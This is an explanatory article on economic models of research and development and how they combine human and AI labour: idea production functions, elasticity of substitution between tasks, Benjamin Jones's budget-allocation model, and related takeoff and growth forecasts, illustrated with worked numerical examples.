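# Combining human and AI labour in models of research and development

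## Research as a production process

Economists often describe research and development as a production process in which people, machines and materials produce knowledge, which later leads to better crops, faster chips or longer lives. An *idea production function* is a formula that gives the rate of progress for a given set of research inputs and the current state of knowledge. Economists first wrote such formulas to explain why economies grow. Now that AI systems do some of the work of researchers, economists and AI forecasters use the same formulas to estimate how much faster research will go when only part of the labour is human. The answer depends heavily on how the formula combines human and AI labour, and on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

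### The law of motion

Most current models build on an equation that goes back to Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

Ȧ = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is the technology level, the stock of knowledge or quality that research improves. In studies of whole economies it is total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. In AI research it is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example: the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold.
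- **Ȧ** ("A-dot") is the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
- **R** is research effort, a single number for everything that goes into the research.
- **λ** is the duplication exponent. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress, for instance because two teams chase the same discovery.
- **β** is idea difficulty, how fast further progress gets harder as A rises.
- **δ** is a constant that sets the units.

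Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, Ȧ/A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β). Suppose λ = 1 and β = 1, and 100 researchers currently improve a technology by 10% a year. Once A has doubled, the same 100 researchers improve it by only 5% a year, and returning to 10% takes 200 researchers. If λ = 0.5, it takes 400, because R must quadruple for R^λ to double.

With β = 0, a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth forever. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model has this form, with λ = 1, so doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Jones objected that the historical record of industrialised countries shows no such relationship. In the modified model, steady growth in A requires steady growth in R, and the long-run growth rate depends on factors such as population growth.

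*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that when research effort grows at a steady exponential rate, the technology level A eventually grows at r = λ/β times that rate. In other words, each doubling of cumulative research effort produces r doublings of A. In the example above, r is 1 when λ = 1 and 0.5 when λ = 0.5.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Its leading case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The working-paper version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) puts β for chips at about 0.2, assuming λ = 1, so each doubling of density required about 15% more research effort than the one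 before. There were more than twenty doublings between 1971 and 2014, and a 15% increase compounded that many times gives roughly the 18-fold rise.

For the US economy as a whole, the same working paper finds that research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while productivity growth fell somewhat, so growth per unit of effort fell 41-fold. Here β is about 3.4. In terms of r, one doubling of effort produced about five doublings of chip density but only 0.3 of a doubling of the economy's productivity. By this measure, chips had the highest return to research effort in the sample. Output per researcher still fell faster for chips (6.8% a year) than for the economy (about 5%), because effort on chips grew so fast that the field used up its ideas sooner.

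Research productivity has not always fallen. On one of two measures of cotton research, it rose slightly between 1969 and 2009, and for cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s before falling. A more basic challenge comes from *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), which uses US Census Bureau data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that the returns to R&D rose sharply. It attributes the disappointing growth to new technology going out of date faster, partly because rivals overtake it. If that is right, a β fitted to the economy's overall growth reflects both how hard ideas are to find and how quickly later ideas make them obsolete, and AI could well change one without the other.

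### What counts as research effort

The law of motion has a single research input, R, but research spending goes to salaries, microscopes, clinical trials, software and computing time. Bloom and colleagues divide R&D spending by the earnings of college-educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. If a field expands by taking on less able people at lower pay, they count for less in this measure. This is also part of the reason the main estimates set λ to 1.

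The choice of which research inputs to count still matters. In the 2017 figures for Moore's law, research productivity fell 8-fold on the narrowest count of semiconductor research across the industry, 26-fold on a broad one, and 347-fold if only Intel's spending counts. Erdil and colleagues raise the same problem for computer chess, where the input could be the handful of people who work on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and might also include the computing power they use to test their ideas. They report that often no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). Estimates of λ and r therefore rest partly on judgement about which inputs matter, though this is not a reason to think that research effort is useless.

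Dividing all spending by a wage works well enough as long as the mix of people and equipment stays roughly stable. When the price of AI labour collapses, a million dollars spent on AI no longer buys the same amount of research as a million dollars spent on salaries, and the relative value of the two changes from year to year. It also depends on how much of each the laboratory already has. A thousand extra AI programmers, for example, add little to a team that is waiting for a clinical trial to finish. A model therefore needs a rule for combining different inputs into R.

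### The task view

The usual rule goes back to a 1998 task-based model by the economist Joseph Zeira. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, explains a simplified version. Production consists of a list of tasks, and workers do each task until it is automated, after which machines do it. Zeira multiplied the tasks together, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. When machines and workers are put to their best uses, output is proportional to K^a · L^(1−a), where K is the quantity of machines, L is the number of workers and a is the automated share of tasks.

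This predicts that as automation spreads, growth should speed up and the owners of machines should take a growing share of income. Neither happened in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people may invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones, so that *a* stays constant. Aghion and colleagues offered another explanation, based on Baumol's cost disease. The products of sectors that improve quickly, like farming, become cheaper, and those sectors shrink as a share of the economy. Sectors that are essential but hard to improve then make up a larger share and slow overall growth.

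They then applied the same reasoning to research. For example, computers now do much of the typing, library work, data analysis and equation-solving that economists used to do by hand, and laboratories have automated much of genome sequencing. A research task in this sense can be as broad as choosing a question or as narrow as running one statistical test.

Treating research as a set of tasks separates two kinds of substitution. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but one task usually can't fully replace another. For example, even excellent data analysis doesn't make up for having no data. Most of the disagreement in this field is about substitution between tasks.

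### Substitution between tasks

The standard tool here is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). For two equally important inputs, x₁ and x₂, it reads

R = [(x₁^θ + x₂^θ) / 2]^(1/θ)

It is a kind of average, and the exponent θ decides which kind. The elasticity of substitution σ expresses the same information in a form that is easier to interpret: if one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, buyers who want the most R for their money raise its quantity relative to the other by about σ percent. The conversion is

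σ = 1/(1−θ)

Some authors write ρ where others write θ, and it converts in the same way.

Suppose two inputs both start at 1, so R is also 1. One input then grows a thousandfold, or a millionfold, while the other stays at 1.

| Type of average | θ | σ | R after 1,000× | R after 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | infinite | 500.5 | 500,000.5 |
| Geometric | 0 | 1 | 31.6 | 1,000 |
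| Harmonic | −1 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 1.999998 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the arithmetic mean, the two inputs are perfect substitutes, so growth in one is enough to raise R without limit. With the geometric mean, which is Zeira's case, R grows more slowly but still without limit. With the harmonic mean, R can never exceed 2, however much the first input grows. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links", because even infinite output of some of them leaves the total finite.

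Every σ below 1 gives a ceiling, but its height varies widely with σ. For two equal inputs the limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.8 and 512 when it is 0.9. The claim that research has bottlenecks in this sense is therefore not very informative without a value for σ.

Aghion and colleagues defend the assumption that σ is below 1 by considering what a higher value would imply. If σ were above 1, researchers would not be necessary, and accumulating machines would be enough to make growth explode even if nobody automated another task. Economies have accumulated machines for two centuries without explosive growth. This is a decent argument against a σ above 1 for research as a whole, but it doesn't show whether σ is closer to 0.3 or 0.9.

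### Moving people to the remaining tasks

The table leaves out something that real laboratories do. When a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it can move to the tasks that are left. Aghion and colleagues build this in. In the notation used here, with machines spread evenly over the automated tasks and people over the rest, their formula for research effort is

R = [a · (K/a)^θ + (1−a) · (L/(1−a))^θ]^(1/θ)

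Suppose that machines do half of the tasks in practically unlimited quantity, and the staff all move to the other half, where they get twice as much done. With σ = 0.5, research effort rises fourfold, compared with only twofold in the table, because the machines and the staff who moved each contribute a doubling. If machines do 90% of the tasks, research effort rises a hundredfold.

The extreme case σ = 0, where research needs every task in fixed proportions, leads to a formula that engineers know as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a job spends a fraction a of its time on steps that become k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

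1 / [(1−a) + a/k]

This is a weighted harmonic mean of k and 1. If the accelerated steps take up half of the time and k = 1,000, the mean is 1.998, as in the table. If they take up 90% of the time, it is 9.9, and it stays below 10 however large k is.

The table and Amdahl's law both give a harmonic mean, but under different assumptions. The table uses σ = 0.5 with nobody changing jobs, while Amdahl's law uses σ = 0 with all the saved time going to the slow steps. Describing the gains from AI as a harmonic mean therefore does not establish how strong the bottlenecks are unless we also know whether the model lets people move between steps.

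### Three unknowns

To predict what AI does to research effort, then, one needs to know three things, which Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the centre of a model of research budgets:

- the share of research tasks that AI can do (a),
- how productive AI is at those tasks, compared with what a person would get done for the same time or money,
- how strongly the remaining tasks hold everything back (σ).

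The first two both count as "better AI", but they have very different effects. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers became much better at inverting matrices, while a person still had to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed frozen in 1950, with machines still improving at their historical pace, 87% of US business productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The exact percentage deserves some suspicion because it relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks industry automated in which year, a step that the paper itself calls "heroic". But the direction is what one would expect with σ well below 1, when improving machines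 at the same tasks soon stops helping much and most of the gain comes from giving them new tasks.

Errors in σ or β matter more for AI research than for other fields, because the output of AI research feeds back into its input. A higher A makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to R, and a higher R raises A again, so the error compounds with every round. The loop speeds up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and slows down if it doesn't.

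Forecasts for the wider economy are sensitive in the same way. Jones and Tonetti run a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both ordinary production and research, using two sets of numbers. If automation continues as it has in US business generally, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. These figures are preliminary. Both runs set σ well below 1, so even in the faster one, incomes become infinite only after machines have taken over the last of the tasks that limit output.

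## Dividing research tasks between people and machines

Benjamin Jones uses one formula to combine the share of tasks that machines can do, their productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. His model describes a laboratory, firm or public institute dividing a fixed research budget between people and machines. "Machines" include AI, microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes. The technology level A can be any outcome that research improves, such as the efficiency of solar cells or how long people with heart disease live.

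### Tasks and who can do them

Jones treats research as a continuum of tasks, which just means that there are so many small ones that machines can take over any fraction of them. If r_j is the amount of work that gets done on task j, research effort is the CES average

R = [average of r_j^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ), where θ = (σ−1)/σ

Jones assumes that σ is below 1 throughout, so neglecting some tasks holds back the whole project. R enters the law of motion with λ = 1.

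In the model, people can do every task and are equally productive at all of them. Machines can do only the automated share a of tasks, and their productivity varies a lot between tasks. A computer may be billions of times faster than a person at arithmetic but only slightly more cost-effective at searching the literature.

### When a machine gets the task

A machine's cost advantage in task j, c_j, is the amount of work it does per dollar divided by the amount a person does per dollar. The laboratory uses a machine for the task if c_j is at least 1, and a person otherwise. Suppose a technician earns $40 an hour and classifies 80 microscope images in that time, or two per dollar. A program that costs $5 an hour and classifies 1,000 images in that time classifies 200 per dollar, so c_j is 100.

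Since the rule assigns tasks by cost, a machine that is slower than a person can still get a task if it is cheap enough. A fall in the price of computing increases machines' cost advantage on the tasks they already do and makes them the cheaper option for some new tasks. Jones notes in a footnote that one could therefore calculate the automated share from the spread of machine productivities across tasks. The main results vary the automated share and the cost advantage separately, which makes their effects easier to see, though in practice the two would probably move together.

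To say how good machines are overall, one has to average their advantages across tasks, and the right kind of average depends on σ:

C = [average of c_j^(−(1−σ))]^(−1/(1−σ))

If machines have advantages of 4 and 100 on two tasks, the ordinary average is 52, but with σ = 0.5 the formula gives about 11. If the advantage of 100 became infinite, C would still be only 16. C depends mostly on the tasks at which machines are weakest, because those tasks hold up the work. Jones first averages the raw productivities and then adjusts for wages and machine prices, which gives the same result. The proof in the paper's appendix shows that C captures everything about the differences between machine tasks that matters for the rate of progress, so two laboratories with very different equipment but the same C, a and σ get the same result from the same budget.

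### Splitting the budget

When a task gets cheaper, the laboratory does more of it, but if σ is below 1, it still spends less on it. If the cost of a task falls by a factor of k compared with the others, the best response is to do k^σ times as much of it, so relative spending on it falls by a factor of k^(1−σ). For example, with σ = 0.5, if the relative cost of a task falls to a quarter, the laboratory does twice as much of it and spends half as much on it, relative to the other tasks.

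A hypothetical laboratory has $9 million a year and σ = 0.5, and its machines do half of the tasks and are on average four times as cost-effective as people. Each machine task gets half as much money as each human task, so the laboratory spends $3 million on machines and $6 million on salaries. Its machine cost share, s, is one third. Jones's main worked case uses these numbers, although the paper specifies s and a and leaves the fourfold advantage implicit. The one third comes from US and OECD statistics, in which labour makes up around two thirds of R&D spending, and σ = 0.5 matches the median field in earlier estimates by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones.

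With the best split, research effort is

R = R₀ · [a·C^(−(1−σ)) + (1−a)]^(−1/(1−σ))

where R₀ is the effort that the same budget would buy if people did everything. For the $9 million laboratory, the bracket is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, and R is 1.78 times R₀. Doubling the budget doubles R₀ and therefore the rate of progress. Setting σ to 0 turns the formula into Amdahl's law, with C as the speed-up.

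### Why a 1% gain is worth s percent

Suppose all the machines in this laboratory become 1% more productive. The laboratory can now get the same machine output for about 1% less, which frees $30,000 of the $3 million it spends on machines. That is a third of 1% of the whole budget, so spending it on everything in proportion raises research effort by a third of 1%.

Economists call this kind of response an elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. In Jones's model, the elasticity of progress with respect to machine productivity equals the machine cost share s.

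The laboratory couldn't do better by putting all of the $30,000 into its most useful tasks, as long as the change is small and the budget is already well spent. The last dollar then buys the same amount of progress in every task, because otherwise the laboratory would have moved money from the less useful tasks to the more useful ones. This is why someone can work out an elasticity from a set of accounts without knowing a, C or σ.

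This only works if the laboratory was free to divide its budget in the best way. If it can't buy as many chips as it wants, or a grant pays only for salaries, another dollar spent on machines would be worth more than another dollar spent on salaries, and s understates the benefit of better machines. The accounts are also often secret. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of AI companies' research spending between people, data, experiment compute and inference compute among the biggest gaps in public data.

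Because s is a share of the budget, the elasticity cannot exceed 1. It also shrinks as machines improve, since a laboratory with better machines spends a smaller share of its budget on them. In the worked case, doubling machine productivity raises progress by 23%, and a hundredfold increase only about doubles it. If the elasticity had stayed at one third, the same hundredfold increase would have raised progress more than fourfold.

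### Large improvements

For large changes one has to go back to the formula for R. The two terms in its bracket, a·C^(−(1−σ)) for machines and 1−a for people, are in the same proportion as spending on machines and on people. As fractions of their total, they are therefore s and 1−s. Now suppose that AI improves in two ways:

- Machines become m times as productive, which multiplies the machine term by m^(−(1−σ)).
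- People keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they used to do. This multiplies the human term by ρ. The machines' share of tasks rises from a to 1−ρ(1−a), so the machine term also grows by a factor of (1−ρ(1−a))/a.

Adding the new terms and raising the sum to the same power as before gives the factor by which progress speeds up:

[m^(−(1−σ)) · ((1−ρ(1−a))/a) · s + ρ(1−s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

The table applies this to the worked case, with σ = 0.5, s = 1/3 and a = 1/2.

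| Human tasks that machines take over | Productivity unchanged | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

If machines take over no new tasks, unlimited machine productivity makes research 2.25 times as fast. The laboratory no longer needs its $3 million for machines, so it can employ 50% more people, which speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from the machine tasks no longer slowing down the rest.

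If machines take over every human task but are no better value than before, progress also rises only 2.25-fold. Very large gains require both more automation and better machines. With unlimited machine productivity, automating 90% of human tasks instead of 50% raises the maximum increase in progress from 9-fold to 225-fold, because a fivefold cut in the remaining human work allows 25 times as much progress.

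Each limit in the unlimited column is u^(−1/(1−σ)), where u is the fraction of the current budget spent on tasks that AI does not do. Salaries are two thirds of the budget, so when AI takes over none of the human tasks, u is 2/3 and the limit is 2.25. When it takes over 90% of them, u is 1/15 and the limit is 225.

The table also shows why s alone isn't enough to predict the effect of automation. A low cost share can mean that machines do very little, or that they do a great deal very cheaply. For example, two laboratories might each spend 10% of their budget on machines, again with σ = 0.5. At the first, machines do 10% of the tasks and are barely worth using. At the second, they do half of the tasks and are 81 times as cost-effective as people. Improving the machines at the tasks they already do speeds up both laboratories equally, by at most 23%. But if machines of the same quality take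 over all the human tasks, the first laboratory gains nothing, while the second becomes 25 times as fast.

### What a tenfold acceleration requires

Writers often use "transformative AI" to mean AI that would change history as much as the industrial revolution did. Economic growth after that revolution was about 10 to 20 times faster than before 1700, so Jones sets the threshold at a tenfold acceleration and works out which improvements in AI would reach it.

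In the worked case, if AI takes over half of the human tasks, the limit is 9, just short of the threshold. AI has to take over at least 53% of them, however good it is. Past that point, the productivity it needs falls quickly:

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Productivity multiple needed for tenfold progress |
|---|---|
| 50% | impossible |
| 60% | 116 |
| 80% | 11 |
| 100% | 4.4 |

Going from 60% to 80% of human tasks therefore has about the same effect as a tenfold improvement in productivity at all of the machine tasks. With weaker bottlenecks (σ = 2/3), the minimum falls from 53% to 30%, so the exact threshold is only a rough estimate.

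Jones's paper is due to appear in a volume on transformative AI edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they conclude from the paper that covering many tasks matters more than being superhumanly good at a few, which is a fair reading. They also credit Jones with demonstrating that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption limit innovation even if AI is unlimited. That claim goes further than the model, whose equations don't include regulators or experiments. The model's user decides which tasks AI can't do, and the formula gives the resulting limit.

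A tenfold acceleration in one research field produces far less than tenfold economic growth. The economy combines the results of many fields, and Jones argues that Baumol's cost disease then holds back the total a second time. Similarly, a cure for heart disease adds fewer years of life if cancer and dementia remain.

### When AI does only some of the machine tasks

The discussion so far has assumed that all machines improve together. But better AI does not make a particle accelerator cheaper to run, and the one third of R&D spending that doesn't go to labour includes buildings, electricity and chemicals. Jones therefore considers a case where AI does only half of the machine tasks and productivity on the other half stays the same.

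If AI becomes infinitely productive at its half, the tasks it doesn't do still take up five sixths of the original budget, with two thirds going to salaries and one sixth to other machines. The limit is (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44, down from 2.25.

The paper stops there, but the same rule gives a much larger effect when AI also takes over human tasks. If AI takes over 90% of them, the limit is 18 rather than 225, because spending on the other equipment now outweighs spending on the remaining people. If AI takes over every human task, the limit is 36, whereas before there was no limit. The minimum share of human tasks that AI must take over for a tenfold acceleration rises from 53% to 78%. So in any field with expensive equipment, it matters a great deal whether AI can make the equipment cheaper or find ways to do without it.

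### Marginal returns to intelligence

Jones presents the model as an answer to Dario Amodei's question of how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raises it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by analogy with economists' marginal returns to labour or capital, meaning the extra output from a little more of either. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots.

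In the essay, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the view that such a system would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. It would be limited by the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherently unpredictable problems, laws and social constraints, and physics. For example, superintelligence might not help a theorist much if data from particle accelerators is scarce.

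Under Jones's formula, if σ is 0.5 and people still have to do more than half of what they now do in research, the country of geniuses can't produce a tenfold acceleration. Amodei, however, guesses that in biology the discovery of major tools and techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing, could speed up tenfold or more. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes.

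This is decent evidence that insight has been scarce, at least in the search for new tools, but weaker evidence about medicine as a whole, because much of the work comes after the insight. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, illustrates this with AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold solved a hard problem on an enormous scale, but designing a drug takes many further steps, often experimental ones, and Jones doesn't expect it to speed up cancer drug discovery tenfold.

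Much of the disagreement is about ρ. Amodei objects to treating AI as a tool for analysing data. He thinks of it as a virtual biologist that does nearly everything biologists do, running experiments through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. In the model, an experiment that a robot runs becomes a machine task, but one that a technician runs on an AI's instructions is still a human task, even if the AI chose the experiment better. The amount of laboratory work robots can take over therefore matters as much here as how clever the AI is.

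The model also accounts poorly for waiting time. Cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months, often at little cost per day, so the delay adds little to a budget. A laboratory can compensate by running many projects at once. This helps if the discoveries are independent, as Amodei thinks many of them are, but not if each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

Amodei expects these constraints to loosen over time, for instance if AI develops laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. One can represent this in Jones's model by lowering ρ each year, but the model does not predict how quickly ρ would fall.

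### What the model holds fixed

Jones assumes that the laboratory can hire as many people and buy as many machines as its budget allows without affecting wages or machine prices, on the grounds that R&D is only about 3% of the economy. This is reasonable for a single laboratory, but less so for the whole AI industry, where companies compete for the same researchers and chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same task structure for AI research but makes the opposite assumption, that the number of researchers, L, and inference compute (the computing power that runs the AI researchers) are both fixed. However productive the AI becomes, research effort can't exceed L·(1−a)^(−1/(1−σ)).

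If we fix the staff of Jones's laboratory in this way, unlimited productivity at existing machine tasks speeds up research 1.5-fold instead of 2.25-fold, because the money saved on machines can't buy more people. With 90% of human tasks automated as well, the limit is 150-fold instead of 225-fold. The difference is much greater for automation without better machines. Full automation made research 2.25 times as fast with fixed prices, but with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of machines it adds only 12.5%, since the same machines have to cover more tasks. Once machines do two thirds of all tasks, they are spread so thinly that further automation adds nothing.

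**Human productivity.** In the model, people are equally good at every task, so the fraction of tasks they keep equals the fraction of salary spending that remains. In a real laboratory, the remaining tasks may be the ones that take people longest or need the most expensive specialists. Suppose AI takes over 90% of human tasks, but the remaining 10% account for 30% of salaries. Those tasks would take up a fifth of the original budget, and the limit would fall from 225 to 25. The formula should therefore use the cost of the remaining tasks, even though their number is easier to measure.

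Jones assumes that machines have the same average advantage at newly automated tasks as at the ones they already do. This is probably too optimistic, at least when machines first take over a task, because laboratories usually automate the easiest tasks first.

In the model, machines can take over existing tasks, but no new tasks appear. The economist Bronwyn Hall, discussing the paper, points to particle physics, where computers transformed some of the central tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones, partly because new tools create new work. Checking AI output is an example of such new work. Jones expects laboratories to add these checks where a single mistake can ruin a project, and suggests that AI that can reliably check its own work may therefore be critical.

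**The difficulty of ideas.** All the multiples above describe the immediate effect, before A has risen. If β is above zero, the acceleration then wears off. Suppose a laboratory's research effort becomes 2.25 times what it would otherwise have been and stays at that multiple, while budgets keep growing at their usual pace. With λ = 1, A eventually settles at 2.25^(1/β) times the level it would otherwise have reached, and its growth rate returns to the old one. Bloom and colleagues put β at about 0.2 for computer chips, which implies a 58-fold gain in density. For the US economy, they put β at 3.1 in the published version of their study (3.4 in the working paper), and the published figure implies a 30% gain in productivity.

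Jones points out that even an acceleration far below tenfold would be very valuable, since raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would bring living standards to about 50 times today's level after 150 years. Growth would increase about 1.44-fold, the same as with unlimited AI at half of the machine tasks. But a single 1.44-fold increase in research effort, with β at 3.1, would eventually leave productivity only about 12% higher than otherwise. To keep growth at 2.6% for 150 years, AI would have to keep improving, or keep taking over more research tasks, for most of that time.

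## Other formulas for combining human and AI labour

In Jones's model, a laboratory divides a budget between people and machines, so it can hire more people or buy more machines. Several other models start from a given number of people and a given amount of AI labour. They differ mainly in how they represent an AI researcher: as an extra colleague, a piece of equipment, a worker who can do only some of the tasks, or a searcher who can find only the easier discoveries. For the same amount of AI labour, these assumptions can change the predicted research effort tenfold.

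Suppose a laboratory has 100 people who divide their time evenly among all research tasks, so research effort R is 100. It then gets AI systems that can do half of the tasks and do as much work on them as 1,900 researchers, and the staff move to the other half. Because the AI's work is spread over only half of the tasks, each automated task gets as much work as it would in a laboratory of 3,800 people. For the same reason, each remaining task gets as much as it would in a laboratory of 200. R is then an average of 3,800 and 200, and σ determines which kind of average.

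| Substitution between tasks | Average of 3,800 and 200 | R | Increase | Limit with unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (σ infinite) | (3,800 + 200) / 2 | 2,000 | 20-fold | none |
| σ = 1 | √(3,800 × 200) | 872 | 8.7-fold | none |
| σ = 0.5 | 2 / (1/3,800 + 1/200) | 380 | 3.8-fold | 4-fold |
| σ = 0 | the smaller of the two | 200 | 2-fold | 2-fold |

The limits in the last two rows come from Tadepalli's ceiling, L·(1−a)^(−1/(1−σ)), which applies whenever σ is below 1. The exponent θ in the CES function is then negative, so the automated half's contribution to the sum, 0.5 × 3,800^θ, shrinks towards zero as the 3,800 grows, leaving only the human term. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 100 × 0.5^(−2), or 400. The laboratory is already at 380, and another 1,900 AI researchers would raise R only to 390.

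### AI as extra people

The simplest formula adds human and AI labour, R = L + X, where X is AI labour measured in researcher-equivalents. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a family of forecasts that work this way. These forecasts begin when AI can do everything a human researcher does, and only the cost of computing limits the number of AI researchers. Better algorithms then act like population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers.

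Adding is reasonable in that situation, but it gives strange results for partial automation. If all 100 people in the example resigned, the formula would still put R at 1,900, even though nobody would be doing half of the tasks.

### AI as research capital

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, treat AI as a kind of research equipment. In the notation used here, their formula is

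Ȧ = δ · (K^s · L^(1−s))^λ · A^(1−β)

where K is computing power and L is the number of scientists, adjusted for ability. This is the σ = 1 case, in which a laboratory that divides its budget well always spends the same share s on computing, whatever computing costs.

They estimated the exponents from deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021, on two standard tests of computer vision, classifying images and finding objects in them. For each paper, they recorded how much computing power the model used and how far it improved on the usual baseline at the time. To measure the researchers' ability, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning papers. The network compressed the authors' track records into a single number that predicts citations and journal quality. This number predicted those outcomes four to five times as well as common measures such as the authors'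 earlier citations.

With both tests combined, 1% more computing power is associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human ability with about 0.3% faster progress. A twentyfold increase in computing power would therefore speed up progress by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.7. The implied machine cost share s is between 29% and 44%, depending on the test and the statistical model.

Besiroglu and colleagues call this roughly five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering, where equipment and software make up about 6% of university spending, but the 6% leaves out buildings, electricity and materials. Computer vision looks fairly ordinary compared with the one third that Jones uses, which counts every cost except labour.

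They then ask what would happen if all American research became as dependent on capital as computer vision. A growing economy can invest in more computers, which speed up research and make the economy grow faster still. If the workforce grows at rate n, A eventually grows at

λ·n / (β − s·λ)

A larger s shrinks the denominator, so growth rises permanently. The predicted productivity growth is 2.1% to 2.4% a year, 1.7 to 2 times the American average since 1948. These rates depend on setting β to 0.5, much lower than the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy, even allowing for the different values of λ used.

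The evidence on σ is more relevant to AI researchers. When Besiroglu and colleagues allowed σ to differ from 1, their estimates clustered tightly around 1, which gives the formula some support, at least over the range of computing budgets in the data. But their method relies on an approximation that is most accurate when σ is close to 1, so the result isn't strong evidence against a value like 0.3.

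The formula also puts no upper limit on R. With s at 0.35, a laboratory could increase R tenfold without hiring anyone if it had about 700 times as much computing power. Such an extrapolation is risky, especially because the computers in this study trained vision models and did not do the researchers' jobs. The study measured how much a team gains from better equipment, so its results don't show what happens when the equipment starts to write the code and choose the next experiment.

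### Gradual automation in larger models

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses the task approach to estimate how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to automate 100%. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the mathematics. The model has separate CES functions for ordinary goods and services, computer hardware research and AI software research. As training runs get larger, AI takes over more of the tasks in each.

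With Davidson's best guess of 2/3 for σ, the example laboratory's research effort rises 5.3-fold, and it could rise at most 8-fold however much AI labour is added. It rises at least 2-fold, because AI takes over a task only if it does at least as much of it as people would, and the staff can then concentrate on the other half of the tasks. If AI does 75% of the tasks, the increase is between 4-fold and 64-fold. A forecast that uses the automated share but not the amount of AI labour can therefore be wrong by a factor of 16.

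The model also reserves a fixed share of tasks for equipment, which neither people nor AI can do. In software research, this equipment is the computing power used for experiments. Progress therefore has a limit even after AI does all the cognitive work. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would raise the economy's output about 6-fold and progress in hardware research about 100-fold. Nobody has good data for either number, but if equipment matters at all, counting only AI researchers will overstate progress after full automation too.

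*GATE* (2025), a model by the research group Epoch AI, has a similar structure. Within an automated task, human and "digital" workers add up. A CES function combines the tasks into a single quantity of labour, and a Cobb-Douglas function (the σ = 1 case) then combines labour with equipment and with fixed resources such as land. This nested arrangement, with one formula inside another, allows tasks to be poor substitutes for each other while labour and equipment replace each other more easily. If labour has an exponent of 2/3 in the Cobb-Douglas function, for example, a 4.7-fold increase in labour raises output 2.8-fold.

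The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power needed to produce one worker's output. Harder tasks need more computing power per worker, so the same chips might supply thousands of workers for routine programming but only a few for designing experiments. For simplicity, the example uses a single figure of 1,900 for all the automated tasks.

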